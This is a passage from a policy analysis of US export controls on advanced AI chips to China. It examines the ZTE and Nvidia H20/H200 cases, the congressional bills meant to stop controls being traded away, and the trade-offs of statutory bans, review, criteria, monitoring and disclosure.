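Dong listed many other possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies, American customers waiting for chips and states that tax Nvidia's profits. A state's loss is easy to estimate. If Nvidia absorbed all of the roughly $600 million in tariffs that its China sales may have incurred in the quarter to October 2026, a state that taxed a tenth of its profits at 9 percent would lose about $5.4 million.

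Rivals would have a harder case. They would have to show that a ruling against the charge would stop the sales that hurt them, but those sales would stop only if the government withdrew the licences. The government might instead keep the licences and drop the charge, and Chinese companies could then buy the same chips, perhaps more cheaply.

The law on fees is therefore a poor safeguard against bargaining. It might stop the government from selling relief from export controls for cash, but it would not stop a president from allowing chip exports in exchange for magnets. It also would not have affected ZTE's $1 billion payment, which was a penalty for breaking the law.

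### What Congress has tried

Congress first tried to undo one of these reversals in 2018, when the Senate passed an annual defence bill with a provision to restore the ban on ZTE. The vote was 85 to 10, but it was on the whole bill, so it overstates support for the provision. According to Wiley Rein's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018), the provision let the president avoid restoring the ban by making a certification to Congress. The House bill only restricted government purchases of ZTE equipment. The final act, which Trump signed that August, also restricted those purchases but did not restore the ban.

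In September 2025 a group of lawmakers wrote to Trump that using the H20 controls as a bargaining chip "seriously undermines the credibility" of the whole system (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025)). The next month the Senate included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China, in the defence bill it passed. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final bill.

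BIS then put the central idea of GAIN AI into its January 2026 rule on the H200, according to a statement from the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The rule gave American customers some of the protection in the bill, but BIS can withdraw it at any time.

| Proposal | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
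| Restoring the ZTE ban (2018) | Brings back the denial order unless the president makes a certification | Passed by the Senate, left out of the final act |
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Gives American customers first call on advanced chips | Passed by the Senate, left out of the final act |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (2026) | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Cleared to join the defence bill, not yet law |
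| Chip Security Act (2026) | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | Cleared to join the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act (2026) | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, giving allies 150 days to match US rules | Cleared to join the defence bill, not yet law |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three 2026 bills, including the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*). In July, Senate leaders planned to include them in an amendment to the Senate defence bill, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). But a Senate vote that month to open debate on the defence bill failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes. Eight days later, the House passed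 its own defence bill by 216 to 212 (Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defence bill that House and Senate leaders were negotiating. On 4 December the text was not yet public, both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it. GAIN AI had also looked secure after the Senate passed it, but this time leaders of both chambers had agreed to the bills in advance.

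Scott said the same day that the door on advanced chips for China must be locked and the key "thrown away" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The AI OVERWATCH Act is much milder. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the ban on Blackwell-class chips would expire around June 2028, while he was still president. The Act would bind him to a restriction already in force and leave BIS free to license the H200 once the Commerce Department had certified to Congress that the sales met certain conditions.

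### How five devices would have worked

Writing a ban into statute is one way to make a control harder to trade away. The table compares it with four others and includes a best guess at what each would have changed.

| Device | ZTE, 2018 | H20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory ban | Trump could not have promised relief without a new law, and ZTE might have collapsed | The July promise of licences would have been worthless, and Washington would have had to offer something else for magnets |
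| Congressional review | A delay of perhaps a month, then probably the same settlement | A similar delay, then probably the same licences |
| Published criteria for relief | ZTE would have known in April what it had to do | The government would have had to say whether relief depended on safe use of the chips or on magnets |
| Suspended penalty with a monitor | BIS already had both in 2017, and ZTE lied anyway | Buyers might have kept the chips on condition that inspectors could check their use |
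| Disclosure | Little, since BIS published its main orders | Outsiders could have seen what BIS licensed and whether Nvidia had to pay |

Congressional review is a limited check on the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let one committee in each chamber examine proposed chip sales for 30 days, according to *US House passes bill to give Congress authority over Nvidia exports* (2026), although the vote that article reports was in committee, not the full House. Congress can overrule an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. If all 100 senators voted, 34 could sustain the veto and let the sale go ahead.

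The Congressional Research Service described a stricter approach in a House bill, H.R. 6875, under which the government could grant certain licences only after Congress had approved them by law. A majority in either chamber could then block a sale by withholding approval. That would have given ZTE's critics in the Senate real power, but it would also make Congress vote on individual shipments and give every supplier a reason to lobby legislators.

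Even a statutory ban depends on the president's willingness to enforce it. The American Action Forum, a think tank, compared the H20 deal with the law against TikTok, which Congress passed largely because of security concerns. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing that law in 2025, and the app stayed available. Nvidia would probably be more cautious than TikTok's American partners about relying on a promise not to prosecute, but a Chinese buyer would risk little by doing so.

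Published criteria would help a target that wants to comply. After the H20 deal, the Progressive Policy Institute, another think tank, argued that officials should base such decisions on impartial analysis and objective security criteria. Criteria would have made it clear that the security reason for the H20 ban differed from the later talk of magnets. But a target could also use them to work out the least it has to do, and BIS can rewrite them, as CNAS warned about the H200 rule. They would be harder to change if they were in a statute, or in a signed settlement like ZTE's.

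Suspended penalties work best when an inspector can check whether the target is keeping its promises. ZTE was desperate, so it admitted a compliance team chosen by BIS. Chinese data centres have less reason to admit inspectors, and Beijing might forbid it.

The Chip Security Act could provide a partial substitute. Nvidia already has software that can indicate which country some of its chips are in, although prototypes of such tools are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. Tracking would help BIS catch smuggling across a border, but it might not distinguish a chip in a permitted Chinese data centre from one in a nearby military laboratory. It also would not show who was using a chip over the internet.

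Disclosure requires little effort and leaves the president free to make a deal. If BIS had released its H200 figures as it approved the licences, outsiders would not have had to wait until a House chairman published them in November 2026. But disclosure would also reveal companies' customers and sales plans to competitors, and a foreign government might find it harder to make a concession if everyone could see what it got in return.

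### Stronger threats and weaker offers

In the earlier example, ruling out a cheap and likely reversal raised a company's expected loss on a forbidden sale from 1.6 to 5, enough to deter the sale. A control that is hard to reverse is therefore the better threat, at least against a company that expects the government to catch it.

Once a ban is in force, requiring Congress to approve relief weakens the target company's incentive to concede. Suppose the company would lose 10 from a lasting ban and could meet the government's demands for 1.5. If officials can promise relief, conceding saves it 8.5. If it must meet the demands first and then wait for Congress, conceding makes sense only if it sees at least a 15 percent chance that Congress will agree. Otherwise it is better off spending the money on other suppliers. A law could reduce this problem by ordering relief automatically when the company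 meets published conditions, though someone would still have to judge whether it had met them.

Writing a control into law also makes mistakes harder to correct. The Progressive Policy Institute asked whether the 2022 chip controls slowed China down or sped up Huawei's chip design, and whether foreign suppliers would replace Nvidia if the H20 ban continued. Nobody could have answered those questions with confidence when the government imposed the controls. BIS can correct a mistake by issuing a new rule, while Congress often waits for the annual defence bill to change a law.

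A control may also be too loose, as BIS's first limits on AI chips were until October 2023. If Congress had written those limits into law and reserved the power to change them, it would have had to pass another act to tighten them while Nvidia kept shipping the A800 and H800. A better statute would set a minimum restriction and let BIS add to it.

The AI OVERWATCH Act limits the harm from a mistake by giving its ban an expiry date. But Chinese companies would then know how long they had to manage without Blackwell chips, and Nvidia would have a date to focus its lobbying on.
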